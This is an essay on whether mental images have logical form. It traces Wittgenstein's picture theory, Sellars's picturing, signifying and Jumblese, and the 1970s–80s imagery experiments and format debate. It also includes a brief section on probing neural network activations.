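# Whether Mental Images Have Logical Form: Sellars, Fodor and the Structure of Internal Representations

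## What it means for a representation to have logical form

A representation is anything that is about something else, as a map is about a region or a sentence is about the weather. Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that they have internal representations, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now describe the numbers inside those networks as representations too. One question about internal representations is whether they are built like pictures or like sentences, for example when someone sees or imagines a cup beside a book.

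Two American philosophers took positions that still shape the debate. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) held that the images at work in perception lack the logical form that judgements have. A judgement is a thought that something is the case, which can be true or false and can serve as a premise. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking needs an inner language with its own sentences. Both could be right, since a mind might use sentences for thinking and something else for imagining. To assess either claim, we need to know what logical form is and how to tell whether an inner state has it.

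### Content, vehicle and format

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, distinguish a representation's content, vehicle and format, which are easy to confuse. The content is what the representation is about. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, and includes only the physical properties that a reader or system responds to. On a paper map, the printed shapes and colours belong to the vehicle, but the type of paper does not. In a brain, the firing rates of cells probably belong to it, but the colour of the cells does not. Format is how a representation is built and how its parts carry content. A photo and a verbal description of the same face differ in format.

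Suppose a drawing on a three-by-three grid shows a cup in outline in the left-hand square of the middle row and a book in outline in the right-hand square. The drawing and the sentence "The cup is left of the book" are both vehicles made of ink marks. Their contents overlap, since anyone who understands either one learns that the cup is left of the book, but their formats differ. In the drawing, position on the page represents position on the table, so moving the cup across the grid changes what the drawing represents. In the sentence, the word "left" expresses the spatial relation, so stacking the words in a column wouldn't change their meaning.

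The marks alone are not always enough to tell one format from another. Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, imagines a dial with five settings that shows how many gallons of water are in a tank, from none to four. Under one rule, every 45 degrees stands for another gallon. Under a second rule, someone has paired the angles with the amounts by rolling a die. The signs and contents are the same, but a person who has learned two settings under the first rule can work out the rest, while a person using the second has to learn each setting separately. Greenberg calls the first rule iconic and the second symbolic. A representation can also mix the two. A seating chart, for example, puts names, which are symbolic, in a layout that matches the room. The grid drawing would become a mixed chart of this kind if the words "cup" and "book" replaced the outlines in its squares.

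### Four questions for a sentence and a drawing

One question about logical form is whether a representation's parts have distinct functions. In the sentence "The cup is left of the book", "the cup" and "the book" name things and "is left of" characterises them. In a drawing of the same scene, no mark stands for *left of*; the relation between the two outlines does that. The cup's outline both stands for the cup and shows its shape. The elements of a picture are also harder to separate than words. Westerhoff (2005), in *Logical Relations between Pictures*, points out that the elements that matter to a picture, such as outline and colour, cannot exist on their own, because nobody can present an outline without some colour or a colour without some shape.

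It is less clear that the drawing names anything. It could be a drawing of this cup, or of any cup that looks like it. *Pictures Have Propositional Content* gives the example of a picture that resembles Churchill, but resembles a wax mannequin of him equally well. Gregory (2020), in *Pictures, propositions, and predicates*, holds that pictures by themselves only characterise things as looking a certain way. On this view, the drawing becomes true or false once someone combines it with another kind of content, for instance by holding it up and saying "This is my desk."

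Ludwig Wittgenstein noted in 1914, as *Visual representation of negation* (2021) recalls, that a picture cannot be denied, and the philosopher Mark Sainsbury wrote in 2005 that "there is no such thing as the negation of a picture." Moving the cup to the right of the book in the drawing is too specific to express "The cup is not left of the book", because that sentence is also true when the two are in the same column. Crossing out the original drawing works, but only among people who share the convention that a cross means "not".

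There is evidence, however, that pictures can express negation. *Visual representation of negation* presents a collection of comic illustrations, some of which do so, and *Can pictures say no or not* reaches a similar conclusion from an analysis and a pilot study of advertisements. These findings are compatible with Sainsbury's claim. He allows that conventions can tie parts of a picture to negative facts, but he rules out an operation that turns any picture into its denial, as "It is not the case that" does for any sentence. A comic in which a reader sees that something is missing does not supply such an operation.

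"Or" causes the same trouble. *On The Reasonable Effectiveness of Relational Diagrams* (2024) asks what Bob should imagine when Alice tells him over the phone that she sees a car that is either blue or has a flat tire. No single image can represent this. If Bob imagines a blue car next to a car with a flat tire, he has imagined two cars and needs a symbol to mark them as alternatives. The logician Sun-Joo Shin concludes that a situation "can only display conjunctive information", meaning facts joined by "and". The grid can't express "all" either, because a drawing of three cups to the left of the book doesn't show that they are all the cups there are. The original drawing can represent "some cup or other", but it can equally represent "this cup", and it has no way to mark the difference.

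Pictures work better as premises. "The cup is left of the book" and "The book is left of the lamp" together imply "The cup is left of the lamp". If we lay a drawing of the cup and book over a drawing of the book and lamp so that the books coincide, the result already shows the cup left of the lamp. Westerhoff gives a subtler example, in which a visitor can see a fresco only from a distance, with two columns always blocking part of it, and pieces the whole together by moving around. He argues that the partial views jointly imply the complete fresco. He then defines conjunctions, disjunctions and negations of pictures using a theory by the logician Arnold Koslow, in which implication requires neither syntax nor truth. This refutes the idea that only sentences can stand in logical relations. However, it does not give any picture a part that means "not", because Koslow's method identifies an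 item's negation by its relations to the other items in a collection, and a collection may contain no item that qualifies.

The sentence leaves out the cup's colour, its size and its distance from the book. The drawing is in black outline, so it leaves out the colour too. Pictures therefore need not show everything, contrary to a common idea. But the drawing cannot leave out the distance, because the cup has to go in some square. Similarly, someone who hears that the cup is left of both the book and the lamp doesn't learn where the book and the lamp are relative to each other, but has to choose positions for them to draw the scene.

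Daniel Dennett used this kind of difference to argue that mental images are more like descriptions than pictures. He observed that an imagined tiger has no definite number of stripes, whereas a picture of a tiger has to show some number. Westerhoff replies with Botticelli's *Annunciation*. The Virgin's halo has a different diameter in the Uffizi painting than on a postcard of it, so the picture they share has no definite halo size. This works better for haloes than for stripes, since a postcard of a tiger picture has as many stripes as the original. A rough sketch is probably a better answer to Dennett, because a few smudged strokes can show that a tiger is striped without showing a definite number of stripes.

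### Grammatical, propositional and logical form

Since the four questions get different answers, the claim that images lack the form of a sentence can mean several things. It might mean that they lack grammatical form, the division into separate subject and predicate symbols that the cup sentence has and the drawing lacks. Sellars thought this division was in one respect superficial, and Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, illustrate this with "The red tomato is on top of the brown table." If boldface means red, italics mean brown, and writing one word above another means that the first thing is on top of the second, then "tomato" in bold above "table" in italics means the same as the sentence without using any predicate symbols. In the same way, "cup" written to the left of "book" could replace the cup sentence, and it would look just like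 the grid with words in its squares.

The tomato expression still has propositional form, the structure by which a representation refers to something and characterises it. The word refers to the tomato, and its being in bold characterises the tomato as red. Sellars extended this idea to animals without language in a 1981 paper, quoted in O'Shea's *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*. He wrote that their representations have no subjects and predicates, but share with sentences "the duality of the functions of referring and characterizing".

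Logical form is a stricter requirement. It is the structure of subject, predicate, negation, connectives such as "or", and quantifiers such as "all" that lets one representation entail or contradict another. According to O'Shea, Sellars held that more sophisticated representation, such as negation and quantification, is possible only with separate subjects and predicates. So the grammatical division matters for representations that involve "not" and "all", though it hardly matters for referring and characterising.

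Writers on images often switch between these without saying so. Sainsbury and the philosopher Tim Crane reason that since pictures have no negation, their content cannot be propositional. *Pictures Have Propositional Content* grants that no picture can depict that something is not the case but denies that the conclusion follows, which seems right. A ship's flag that means "I have a pilot on board" is true or false, and would be even if the signal code had no flag for "not". The lack of negation is evidence against logical form but not against the other two. The paper's thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because its author is inclined to treat a picture's content as a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things could be that fit the picture. A picture can have such a content without any particular structure among its parts.

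The tomato example also raises a difficulty with Sellars's vocabulary, because he uses the idea of a picture in two ways. In the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains, picturing is a natural correspondence between objects in the world and bits of language, taken simply as marks and noises. Sentences can picture in this sense. In the second, the picture-like item is what Sellars calls an image-model, a view of an object from a particular standpoint, which imagination builds during perception. Sachs (2017), in *Sentience and Sapience*, explains this with Sellars's example of an apple. The perceiver sees only the red facing side, but imagination supplies the white inside. Sellars denies that image-models have logical form, which does not imply that sentences fail to picture.

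### Compositionality and systematicity

A system of representation is compositional when the meanings of its parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* illustrates this with formulas of logic: "if A then B" can change from true to false when A and B trade places, or when "and" replaces "if". Someone who knows the word "spoon" and understands the cup sentence will understand "The spoon is left of the book" at first hearing. Pictures are also compositional, but more loosely, in that a picture of a thing has parts that depict parts of the thing. Fodor calls this the Picture Principle, which Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani cite in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*. Half of the cup's outline shows half of the cup, but the words "of the" in the sentence stand for no part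 of the scene.

Systematicity is a property of abilities. Thought is systematic to the extent that people who can think one thing can also think its recombinations. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A traveller who has memorised whole sentences from a phrasebook lacks this ability in the foreign language, and may be able to ask where the station is but no other question about stations. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn took the systematicity of thought as a sign that thoughts have the structure of sentences. But anyone who can draw the cup to the left of the book can also draw the book to the left of the cup. At least for contents that fit on a grid, we should therefore expect systematicity whether the representations are sentences or images.

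### Finding the format of an inner state

We cannot inspect inner states as we can ink marks, and introspection does not settle the format of a mental image. An imagined cup and book seem much like a picture of a cup and a book, but the dispute, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, is about representations that lie beneath anything a thinker can introspect. Similarly, a scene on a computer screen may come from a file that stores a colour for every dot, or from a file of written instructions such as "cup, column one", and a viewer cannot tell which from the look of the screen.

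Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani are wary of comparing internal representations with public pictures and sentences. Public pictures and sentences get their contents partly from conventions and from what people intend to communicate, and they serve readers who interpret them. Other parts of the brain respond to a brain state mechanically, without interpreting it, so its format may resemble nothing that anyone has put on paper. The four questions can still be asked as questions about what a system can do with its states.

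An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed into it and the strengths of those connections. Training adjusts the strengths over many examples until the outputs are good. An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that makes up the network's internal state at one point in its processing. After a large language model processes "The cup is left of the book", one of its layers may hold a list of several thousand numbers that looks nothing like a sentence or a grid.

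One way to extract information from the list is to train a *probe*, a small second model that learns to read one piece of information from activation vectors. An experimenter runs thousands of sentences about cups and books through the network, records the vector for each, labels each vector by whether the sentence puts the cup on the left, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe then succeeds on sentences that were not in its training set, the information was present in the vectors, but the network may not have used it.

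To test whether the network uses the information, researchers make an *intervention*, which means they change the internal state and see whether behaviour changes. They might take the vector for "The cup is left of the book", alter the numbers that the probe relied on, let the network continue, and ask it which object is on the left. If the answer switches from the cup to the book, while answers about unrelated matters stay the same, those numbers helped produce the answer.

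Even that is evidence about content and use more than about format, since editing either an inner sentence or an inner map could switch the answer. The side effects of an edit are better evidence about format. When someone moves the cup on a grid that also contains a lamp and a spoon, its relations to both change together, whereas in a list of sentences, each relation has to be corrected separately. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo describe the same contrast between a tree diagram of a social hierarchy and a set of sentences about who outranks whom. An experimenter who shifts only the cup's position can check whether the answers about its relations to the lamp and the spoon change too. If they do, that favours something map-like, though a system with inner sentences might also correct one sentence and infer the rest.

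## 1921–1968: from Wittgenstein's picture theory to Sellars's picturing and signifying

*Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (Wittgenstein, 1922), first published in German a year earlier, treats sentences as a kind of picture. Sellars adopted this influential theory of language around 1960 and split it in two. He used "signifying" for what a sentence means and "picturing" for the way sentences, as marks and noises, correspond to the things around the people who produce them.

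### How a sentence can be a picture

Wittgenstein starts from the claim that the world consists of facts, not things. A cup and a book are things, while it is a fact that the cup is to the left of the book. (His objects are simple, and a cup is not, but the example shows the structure.) The most basic facts are combinations of objects. A picture models such a combination with elements that stand for the objects, and the way the elements are related represents that the objects are related in the same way.

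A September 1914 entry in Wittgenstein's notebooks mentions a court in Paris that used dolls to represent a motor accident. The dolls represent nothing about the accident until someone arranges them. If that person puts the toy car on the wrong side of the toy street, the model is false, but everyone in court still understands it. Wittgenstein concludes that nobody can tell from a picture alone whether it is true, and that we have to compare it with reality.

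The model works because toy cars can stand in the same spatial relations as real cars. Wittgenstein calls this shared possibility the picture's form of representation. A spatial picture can represent anything spatial and a coloured one anything coloured. Not every picture is spatial, but he holds that the elements of every picture can combine in ways that match how the depicted objects can combine. He calls this common feature logical form.

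Wittgenstein's disagreement with the view that pictures lack logical form is mostly verbal. A grid drawing of the cup and the book has logical form in his sense even though it has no mark for "not". Later in the *Tractatus* he says his fundamental thought is that words such as "not" and "or" do not represent anything in sentences either. The picture theory therefore applies directly only to the simplest sentences. He builds the others from these by operations that determine whether the whole is true from which of its parts are true.

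Wittgenstein thinks that print hides how a sentence resembles a model made with dolls. A printed sentence looks like a long word, which made it possible for the logician Gottlob Frege to treat sentences as compound names. Wittgenstein suggests imagining a sentence made of tables, chairs and books instead of written signs, so that the positions of these objects express its sense. He applies the same idea to "aRb", the logician's notation for "a stands in the relation R to b". In his view, this is expressed by the fact that "a" stands in a certain relation to "b", with an "R" between them, rather than by the complex sign "aRb" itself.

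### What Sellars found wrong with it

On this theory, picturing connects one fact with another, since the arrangement of the words is a fact and so is the arrangement of the things. Sellars objected that facts are not items in the world in addition to cups and books, and that when we speak of the fact that the cup is left of the book, we are speaking indirectly about a true statement. A relation between sentences and facts would then connect language with more language, and describing it would add little to the truism that "The cup is left of the book" is true if and only if the cup is left of the book. In "Truth and 'Correspondence'" (1962), Sellars accepts such truisms but looks for another correspondence that is a matter of fact, like that between a footprint and a shoe.

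The *Tractatus* also doesn't fully explain what connects the elements of a picture with their objects. Wittgenstein writes that we use the written or spoken sign as a projection of a possible situation, and that the method of projection is "the thinking of the sense of the proposition." That may work for written signs, because someone can think while reading them. But he also says that a thought is a logical picture of the facts. If so, its elements need a method of projection too, and another thought can't supply it without starting a regress.

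Wittgenstein used his picture theory to explain both what a sentence means, even when it is false, and how it can fit the world. Sellars used separate relations to explain the two.

### Signifying

Sellars analysed "'Rot', in German, means red" as a classification, although it looks like a report of a relation between a word and a colour. The speaker assumes that the hearer can already use the English word "red" and puts the German word in the same class, as a word that does in German what "red" does in English. In the notation Sellars invented for such classes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, dots around a word make a common noun that applies to anything, in any language, with the same role. The German statement becomes "'Rot's, in German, are •red•s", so "means" is a special form of "is" or "are". Similarly, calling a piece of wood a bishop tells us how it moves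 in chess and does not report a relation between the wood and some further thing.

The role of a word has three parts. People respond to what they perceive by saying something, for example "That's red" at the sight of a tomato. They infer one statement from another. And they act on what they have said, as when someone says she will take the red one and takes it. The inferences include formally valid ones, but Sellars also included the step from "This is red" to "This is coloured" and even from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet". He thought such inferences largely determine what the words mean.

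Sellars explains truth in terms of rules as well. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), a true statement is one that is correctly assertible, given the semantic rules of the language and whatever information those rules call for. This covers statements in arithmetic, law and morality, which nobody expects to map anything nearby. But he held that in any language that describes the physical world, the simplest factual statements must together also form a map of the speakers' surroundings.

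### Jumblese

It is hard to see how a sentence like "a is blue" could be a map, because "a" names an object and "blue" seems to name a colour. In *Naming and Saying* (1962), Sellars accepts Wittgenstein's view that configurations of names express configurations of objects, and asks what the objects are. The philosopher Gustav Bergmann held that the simplest facts contain particular things and a universal, such as the colour blue, joined by a tie called exemplification. Sellars argued that they contain only particular things. To make this plausible, he described an imaginary language, Jumblese, that has no predicates.

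Suppose "a" names a cup, and compare "a is blue" with "a is red". In the first sentence the name has the property of standing to the left of "is blue", and in the second it has the property of standing to the left of "is red". A reader learns the cup's colour from these properties of the name. Other properties of the name would serve equally well. As in the example of the tomato on the table, we can leave out the predicates and use bold for blue, italics for red, and one name above another for "is on top of".

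| What the sentence means | How the names look in English | How the names look in Jumblese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a is blue | "a" stands before "is blue" | **a** |
| a is red | "a" stands before "is red" | *a* |
| a is on top of b | "a" and "b" stand on either side of "is on top of" | "a" stands above "b" |
| a is blue, b is red, and a is on top of b | three sentences of the kinds above | **a** stands above *b* |

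Nothing in the last row of the Jumblese column corresponds to the English words "is blue". If Jumblese speakers can say the same things with names alone, predicates in English are auxiliary devices. We put "is blue" after a name to give the name a property, as we might put a flag on a pin in a wall map, and this does not name a second thing. Wittgenstein's remark about "aRb" can naturally be read the same way, with only "a" and "b" standing for anything.

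Sellars's view avoids a problem about what holds a fact together. If "blue" names a thing, then the cup and blueness seem to need something to connect them, and if we name the connection too, we have three things to connect. Bergmann answered that exemplification is not one more thing and needs no further tie. In Jumblese the problem doesn't arise, since a bold "a" has only one name in it.

Jumblese is weaker as an argument that universals do not exist. A defender of universals can say that the bold type now stands for blueness, so Jumblese still has a sign for the universal, just a different one. It is also uncertain whether Wittgenstein would have agreed with Sellars about objects. Sellars attributed to him the view that all objects are particulars, but Wittgenstein had written in a notebook entry of June 1915 that relations and properties are objects too.

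Jumblese also has no clear way to deny something. A name in ordinary type might mean that its bearer is not blue, or only that nobody has described it yet. To distinguish these, speakers have to add a sign for "not" or another type style for each denial. "Everything blue is heavy" is even harder to express, because it isn't about any named object. Jumblese as it stands therefore has propositional form but little of the structure that logic needs.

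### Picturing

In Jumblese a sentence is plainly a physical thing with physical properties. If there are coloured blocks on a table and a sheet of paper has a Jumblese name for each block, we can pair each written name *t* with a block *f(t)*, and each feature *P* of the names with a feature *g(P)* of the blocks. Bold might go with blue, italic with red, and one name being above another with one block being on top of another. The sheet pictures the blocks correctly if, whenever a name *t* has the feature *P*, the block *f(t)* has the feature *g(P)*. It pictures them completely if the reverse also holds. Sellars did not use these symbols, but they capture what he meant by a correspondence between two sets of natural objects, neither of which includes facts.

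The features need not resemble each other; bold type, for example, is nothing like blue. As described so far, then, picturing in Sellars's sense is too easy to achieve. If a handful of gravel were varied enough, someone could pair pebbles with blocks, and features of the pebbles with features of the blocks, so that everything matched. Something must therefore determine which pairing is the real one.

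In human language, Sellars found this correspondence in the habits of speakers. People learn rules, such as that blue things ought to be called blue, and as he put it in "Truth and 'Correspondence'", "Espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities of performance." Speakers who accept the rule will tend to produce the word "blue" when blue things are in view and they have reason to mention the colour. An observer could record this regularity without mentioning rules. The rules explain why the correspondence exists, but the correspondence itself is as natural as the one between tree rings and years of growth. *Science and Metaphysics* adds that a simple factual assertion is correct because the sentence is a correct picture by the standards of the language, not the other way round.

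Sellars restricted picturing to basic statements about particular matters of fact, the kind people use to report what they see and guide what they do. "Seven is prime" and "There is no cup or there is no book" do not picture. Such sentences have meaning through their roles in inference, and they help speakers decide which basic statements to accept.

### The robot that keeps a record

Sellars introduced the distinction in "Being and Being Known" (1960), a lecture on a doctrine of Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas held that the mind knows things by coming to share their form. Sellars thought this was partly right but mixed a likeness in meaning with a likeness between two natural systems. He described a robot to isolate the natural likeness.

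The robot moves around and sends out radiation, which comes back in patterns that depend on the shape and position of nearby objects. In response to a pattern, it prints a line on an internal tape, for example "Triangular object at place p, time t". It can rescan the tape, and its wiring makes it print further lines that follow from earlier ones by logic and mathematics. If the tape has several entries for lightning with thunder shortly afterwards, and none for lightning without it, the robot generalises and prints a line to the effect that thunder always follows lightning. At the next flash, it prints "thunder" for a slightly later time, before any sound has arrived. Its wiring also links lines on the tape to movements, so that its behaviour suits its surroundings.

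Sellars holds that such a robot comes to contain an increasingly adequate and detailed picture of its environment. The marks on its tape picture the environment because of how the robot adds to the tape, scans it and responds to it, all of which depends on the wiring. An identical tape printed by accident would picture nothing. Sellars borrows Wittgenstein's phrase and finds the "method of projection" in the robot's processes. This fills the gap in the *Tractatus*, because the robot's mechanism connects the marks with their objects without anyone having to think the marks' sense.

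Sellars puts words like "observations", "inferences" and "resolutions" in quotation marks, and says that in using them we talk about the robot in human terms. A full description of the radiation, the tape and the wiring would cover the picturing without mentioning meaning. To say that a mark on the tape signifies lightning, we have to treat the robot's marks as a language and find that this mark has the role in it that "lightning" has in ours. Sellars thought that such a translation presupposes the picturing, since a mark with no regular connection to lightning could not have that role. But translating the mark means classifying it, and the wiring, however complex, does not amount to a classification.

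The robot also has no one to correct it. On Sellars's general view, the roles of words depend on norms that a community maintains, and a lone machine with fixed wiring can break down without violating any rule it accepts. In *A cybernetic theory of persons*, Sachs explains the contrast between picturing and signifying using cybernetics, the study of control through feedback founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He interprets picturing as cycles in which a system acts, registers the result and adjusts, and signifying as coordination. This fits the robot well, because its tape is useful only as part of a loop from radiation to printing to movement, and the robot has no other speakers to coordinate with.

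### Thoughts on the model of speech

Sellars had by then already argued that thoughts are in some ways like sentences. He made the argument in three lectures at the University of London in March 1956, which he published as "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He imagines a community whose members can talk about public objects, behaviour and what each other's words mean, but have no notion of anything going on inside a person. One of them, Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he proposes that inside each person there are episodes that resemble speech, and that these episodes lead to spoken sentences when people think out loud.

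Jones builds his theory the way a physicist models a gas on tiny bouncing balls, while specifying that the balls have no colour. He models thoughts on speech, so the inner episodes he posits are about things, can be true or false, and can imply or contradict one another. But they make no sound and involve no hidden tongue. Once Jones has taught the others his theory, they learn to report their own thoughts directly, without first observing their behaviour.

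Thoughts have logical form in Sellars's account because he models them on utterances that have it, not because anyone observed it in a brain. The theory requires only that a thought play a role like that of a sentence, and leaves open what sort of physical state it is. Jones later adds sense impressions to explain why people sometimes seem to see a red triangle where there is none. He models these on coloured and shaped things rather than on sentences about them.

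### Why picturing is not a test for images

An event in someone's nervous system can signify because it can have the role of the sentence "The cup is left of the book". The same event is also a natural object, and together with others like it, it may picture cups and books by corresponding to them in the way the robot's tape corresponds to triangles and lightning.

Sentences can picture as well as signify. The robot's picture of the world consists of lines such as "Triangular object at place p, time t", which have separate words in a fixed order. A television camera could have stored the same scene as an array of dots, and that might have pictured it too. Picturing also doesn't require an iconic rule. Greenberg's dial could picture the amounts of water under the symbolic rule, provided that the device applied it consistently, because the settings would still correspond to the amounts.

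Structural correspondence between inner states and the surroundings therefore does not show that those states are images, or that they lack logical form. Sellars needed an argument that did not rest on this correspondence when he denied, in the 1970s, that the image-models of perception have the form of judgements.

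## 1971–1989: the experiments on mental images and the dispute over their format

In the 1970s psychologists began to study the format of mental images by timing people who used them. One side thought that imagining relies on an iconic, or picture-like, format, while the other thought it relies on the same discursive, or sentence-like, format as the rest of thinking. Psychologists called discursive representations "propositional", although they did not mean sentences of English.

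Sober's *Mental Representations* (1976) describes how reaction times can bear on the question of format. An experimenter supposes that the mind stores information in a certain form and works on it with certain operations. If so, people should take longer to solve problems that need more operations. The method tests the supposed format and operations together, which later turned out to be its main weakness.

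### Mental rotation

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing depicted ten cubes joined in a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object in different orientations. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, so participants couldn't tell them apart by spotting a part that only one of them had. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

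The eight participants were wrong about 3% of the time. When two identical objects had the same orientation, participants took about one second to respond. The time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. All eight said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate of this imagined rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second.

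Half of the "same" pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, like a photo turned on a table. The other half differed by a rotation in depth, like a statue turned on its base, which hides some surfaces and reveals others. Turning a flat picture never reveals a new surface, yet people were just as fast with rotations in depth. So whatever they were rotating represented the object in three dimensions and was not much like a photo.

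To check whether people spent most of the time working out which way to turn the object, Shepard and Metzler ran blocks of trials in which everyone knew the axis and direction in advance. Response times still rose linearly with the angle of rotation and were at most 20% shorter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result seemed to be a problem for the idea that the mind works like a digital computer, because it suggested that thinking uses analog representations, which can vary smoothly along with what they represent.

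### Scanning an imagined map

In 1973, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn asked people to picture an object such as a speedboat, focus on the motor, and then look for another part. They took longer to find the anchor than the porthole, which was closer to the motor. But there were also more parts between the motor and the anchor, so people could have been going through a list of parts in order. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, separated the effect of distance from that of the number of parts by using letters on a line, with zero, one or two other letters to pass at each of three distances. People took longer when there were more letters to pass, but also when the distance was greater and the number of letters was the same. Going through an ordered list of letters would not explain the effect of distance.

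In their best-known experiment, 11 students learned a map of an island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. They drew it from memory until every location was within about six millimetres of the right place. Then they pictured the map, focused on one object, and heard a word. If the word named something else on the map, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven locations formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Average response time increased almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

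Kosslyn and colleagues then gave a new group different instructions. The group pictured the map and focused on an object as before, but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the map. The correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09, so distance made practically no difference. The researchers argued that if a hidden list with distances in it had produced the earlier result, it should have done so here too. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since people could have consulted a plain list of the seven names with no distances in it.

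Another group zoomed in on the starting object until the rest of the island was out of view, and responded once they could "see" the other object. The experimenters said nothing to this group about scanning or a speck, and did not expect distance to matter, but the correlation between distance and response time was 0.89. This group was not significantly slower than the group that imagined the speck, although zooming in should have lengthened all the distances on the image and so slowed the responses.

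### Kosslyn's functional space

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) compared a mental image to the display that a computer program produces on a screen from stored data. Kosslyn did not think that there is a small map in the head with distances in centimetres. In *The medium and the message in mental imagery* (1981), he called the display a surface representation. The mind generates it from information in long-term memory, which he called a deep representation.

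The space of the display is functional, which means that its layout depends on how processes move between its parts. A computer can store the drawing of the cup and the book as an array with one entry for each square of the grid. The entries for two neighbouring squares could be held in circuits at opposite ends of the machine, but they still count as neighbours because the program can move from one to the other in a single step. Distance in such a space is roughly the number of steps between two entries, so Kosslyn expected scanning times to increase with distance even though nothing in the head need be laid out like a map.

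Kosslyn and colleagues also used "functional" to mean the opposite of "epiphenomenal". The lights that flash on the outside of a computer while it adds are epiphenomenal, because they vary with the calculation but contribute nothing to it. The images that people experience might be like those lights. To show that images are functional in this sense, Kosslyn and colleagues looked for cases where the spatial properties of an image affect how people perform.

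In one such case, people associate claws with cats more strongly than they do heads, although the head is larger. When they only had to confirm that cats have these parts, they were faster with small, strongly associated parts such as claws, but when they had to find the parts on a mental image, they were faster with large ones such as the head. If they had been reading down a list of properties in order of association, they would have been faster with claws both times.

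In other experiments, people imagined walking towards an object until it began to overflow their mental image. The larger the object, the greater the distance at which they said this happened. For pictures they had just seen, their distance estimates implied about the same visual angle whatever the object's size, as if the mental display had a fixed width.

Behaviourists had objected that a picture in the head needs a little person to look at it, whose own vision would then need explaining. Sober answers that a fairly primitive machine can divide a picture into squares and count the red ones. If the "mind's eye" consists only of operations this simple, it does not need the abilities of a whole person.

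### Whether people simulate seeing

In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), Pylyshyn argued that the results on scanning and rotation come from tacit knowledge, which people use but may be unable to state. Everyone knows that a moving speck takes longer to cover a longer distance. If an experimenter asks people to imagine a speck flying from the hut to the tree, they will imagine it taking an amount of time that suits the distance, whatever format their mental images have. They also know that a turning object has to pass through the positions in between.

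As evidence, Pylyshyn pointed out that changing the instructions or the exact form of the task can strongly affect both scanning and rotation, in ways that make sense given what people believe and want. He called such processes cognitively penetrable. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) presents the choice as between the mind's architecture, its fixed machinery, and knowledge that people use to simulate what they would see. When someone imagines a light going out at the hut and another coming on at the tree, nothing has to travel, so the effect of distance should disappear if tacit knowledge produces it.

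The speck experiment is vulnerable to this objection because its instructions described a movement. Kosslyn and colleagues had found that none of the participants suspected the hypothesis, even when they heard it afterwards. This is a weak reply, because Pylyshyn's objection requires only that participants knew how looking at a real map works. The results from the group that zoomed in are better evidence for Kosslyn, since nobody asked that group to imagine any movement, though they could still have simulated a shift of gaze.

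An experiment with imagined faces is also hard to interpret. People focused on the mouth and then checked the eyes, and they generally took longer when they had imagined a larger face. But when Kosslyn and colleagues used the times for half-size faces to predict the times for faces twice as long, the predictions were clearly wrong. The researchers suggested that people may have halved the height on some trials and the area on others. Someone simulating a larger face might be equally imprecise.

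In *The medium and the message in mental imagery*, Kosslyn replied that Pylyshyn's alternative was deficient in several respects and that none of the objections damaged his own theory. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) provided more direct evidence when they found that people's scanning rates in imagery and perception were highly correlated. People who knew only that longer distances take longer to scan would not know how fast to scan an image to match their speed in perception. The correlation therefore makes a simple version of the tacit-knowledge account less plausible, although some people may just be slower at both tasks. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) concluded that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and that evidence about the brain would be crucial.

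### Anderson's argument that behaviour cannot settle format

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could show whether images are pictorial or propositional. A representation does nothing until some process uses it, so an experiment tests only the pair. If we change the format, we can change the process to compensate. Here is one row of objects in two formats:

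```
Grid:  cup | empty | empty | book | lamp
List:  cup at 1, book at 4, lamp at 5
```

A system that moves across the grid one square at a time takes three steps from the cup to the book and four to the lamp, so its response times increase with distance. A system with the list can produce the same times by starting at 1 and adding 1 until it reaches the target's number. Either system could instead reach the target in a single step, by jumping to its labelled square or looking up its number, and then distance would make no difference. An increase in time with distance is therefore evidence that the system goes step by step, which it can do with either format.

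Anderson gave a general proof. Suppose that a theory encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal state *E(S)*, transforms internal states by a process *T*, and turns them into responses by a process *D*. Let *f* translate each state into a state in another format, without giving two states the same translation, and suppose that a computation can reverse it. A rival theory can then use these processes:

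- It encodes the stimulus as *f(E(S))*.
- It transforms a state by translating it back, applying *T*, and translating the result forward again, or *T\* = f T f⁻¹*.
- It responds by translating the state back and applying *D*, or *D\* = D f⁻¹*.

Each step in one theory has a counterpart in the other, so the two theories predict the same responses. They also predict the same response times if the corresponding steps take equally long.

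The rival theory does not have to translate back and forth. Anderson's example is a person who has to decide whether a tilted letter R is normal or mirror-reversed. In one theory, the person stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turns the grid a little at a time. In another, the person stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, including their angles to its axis, and changes the number for the letter's orientation a little at a time.

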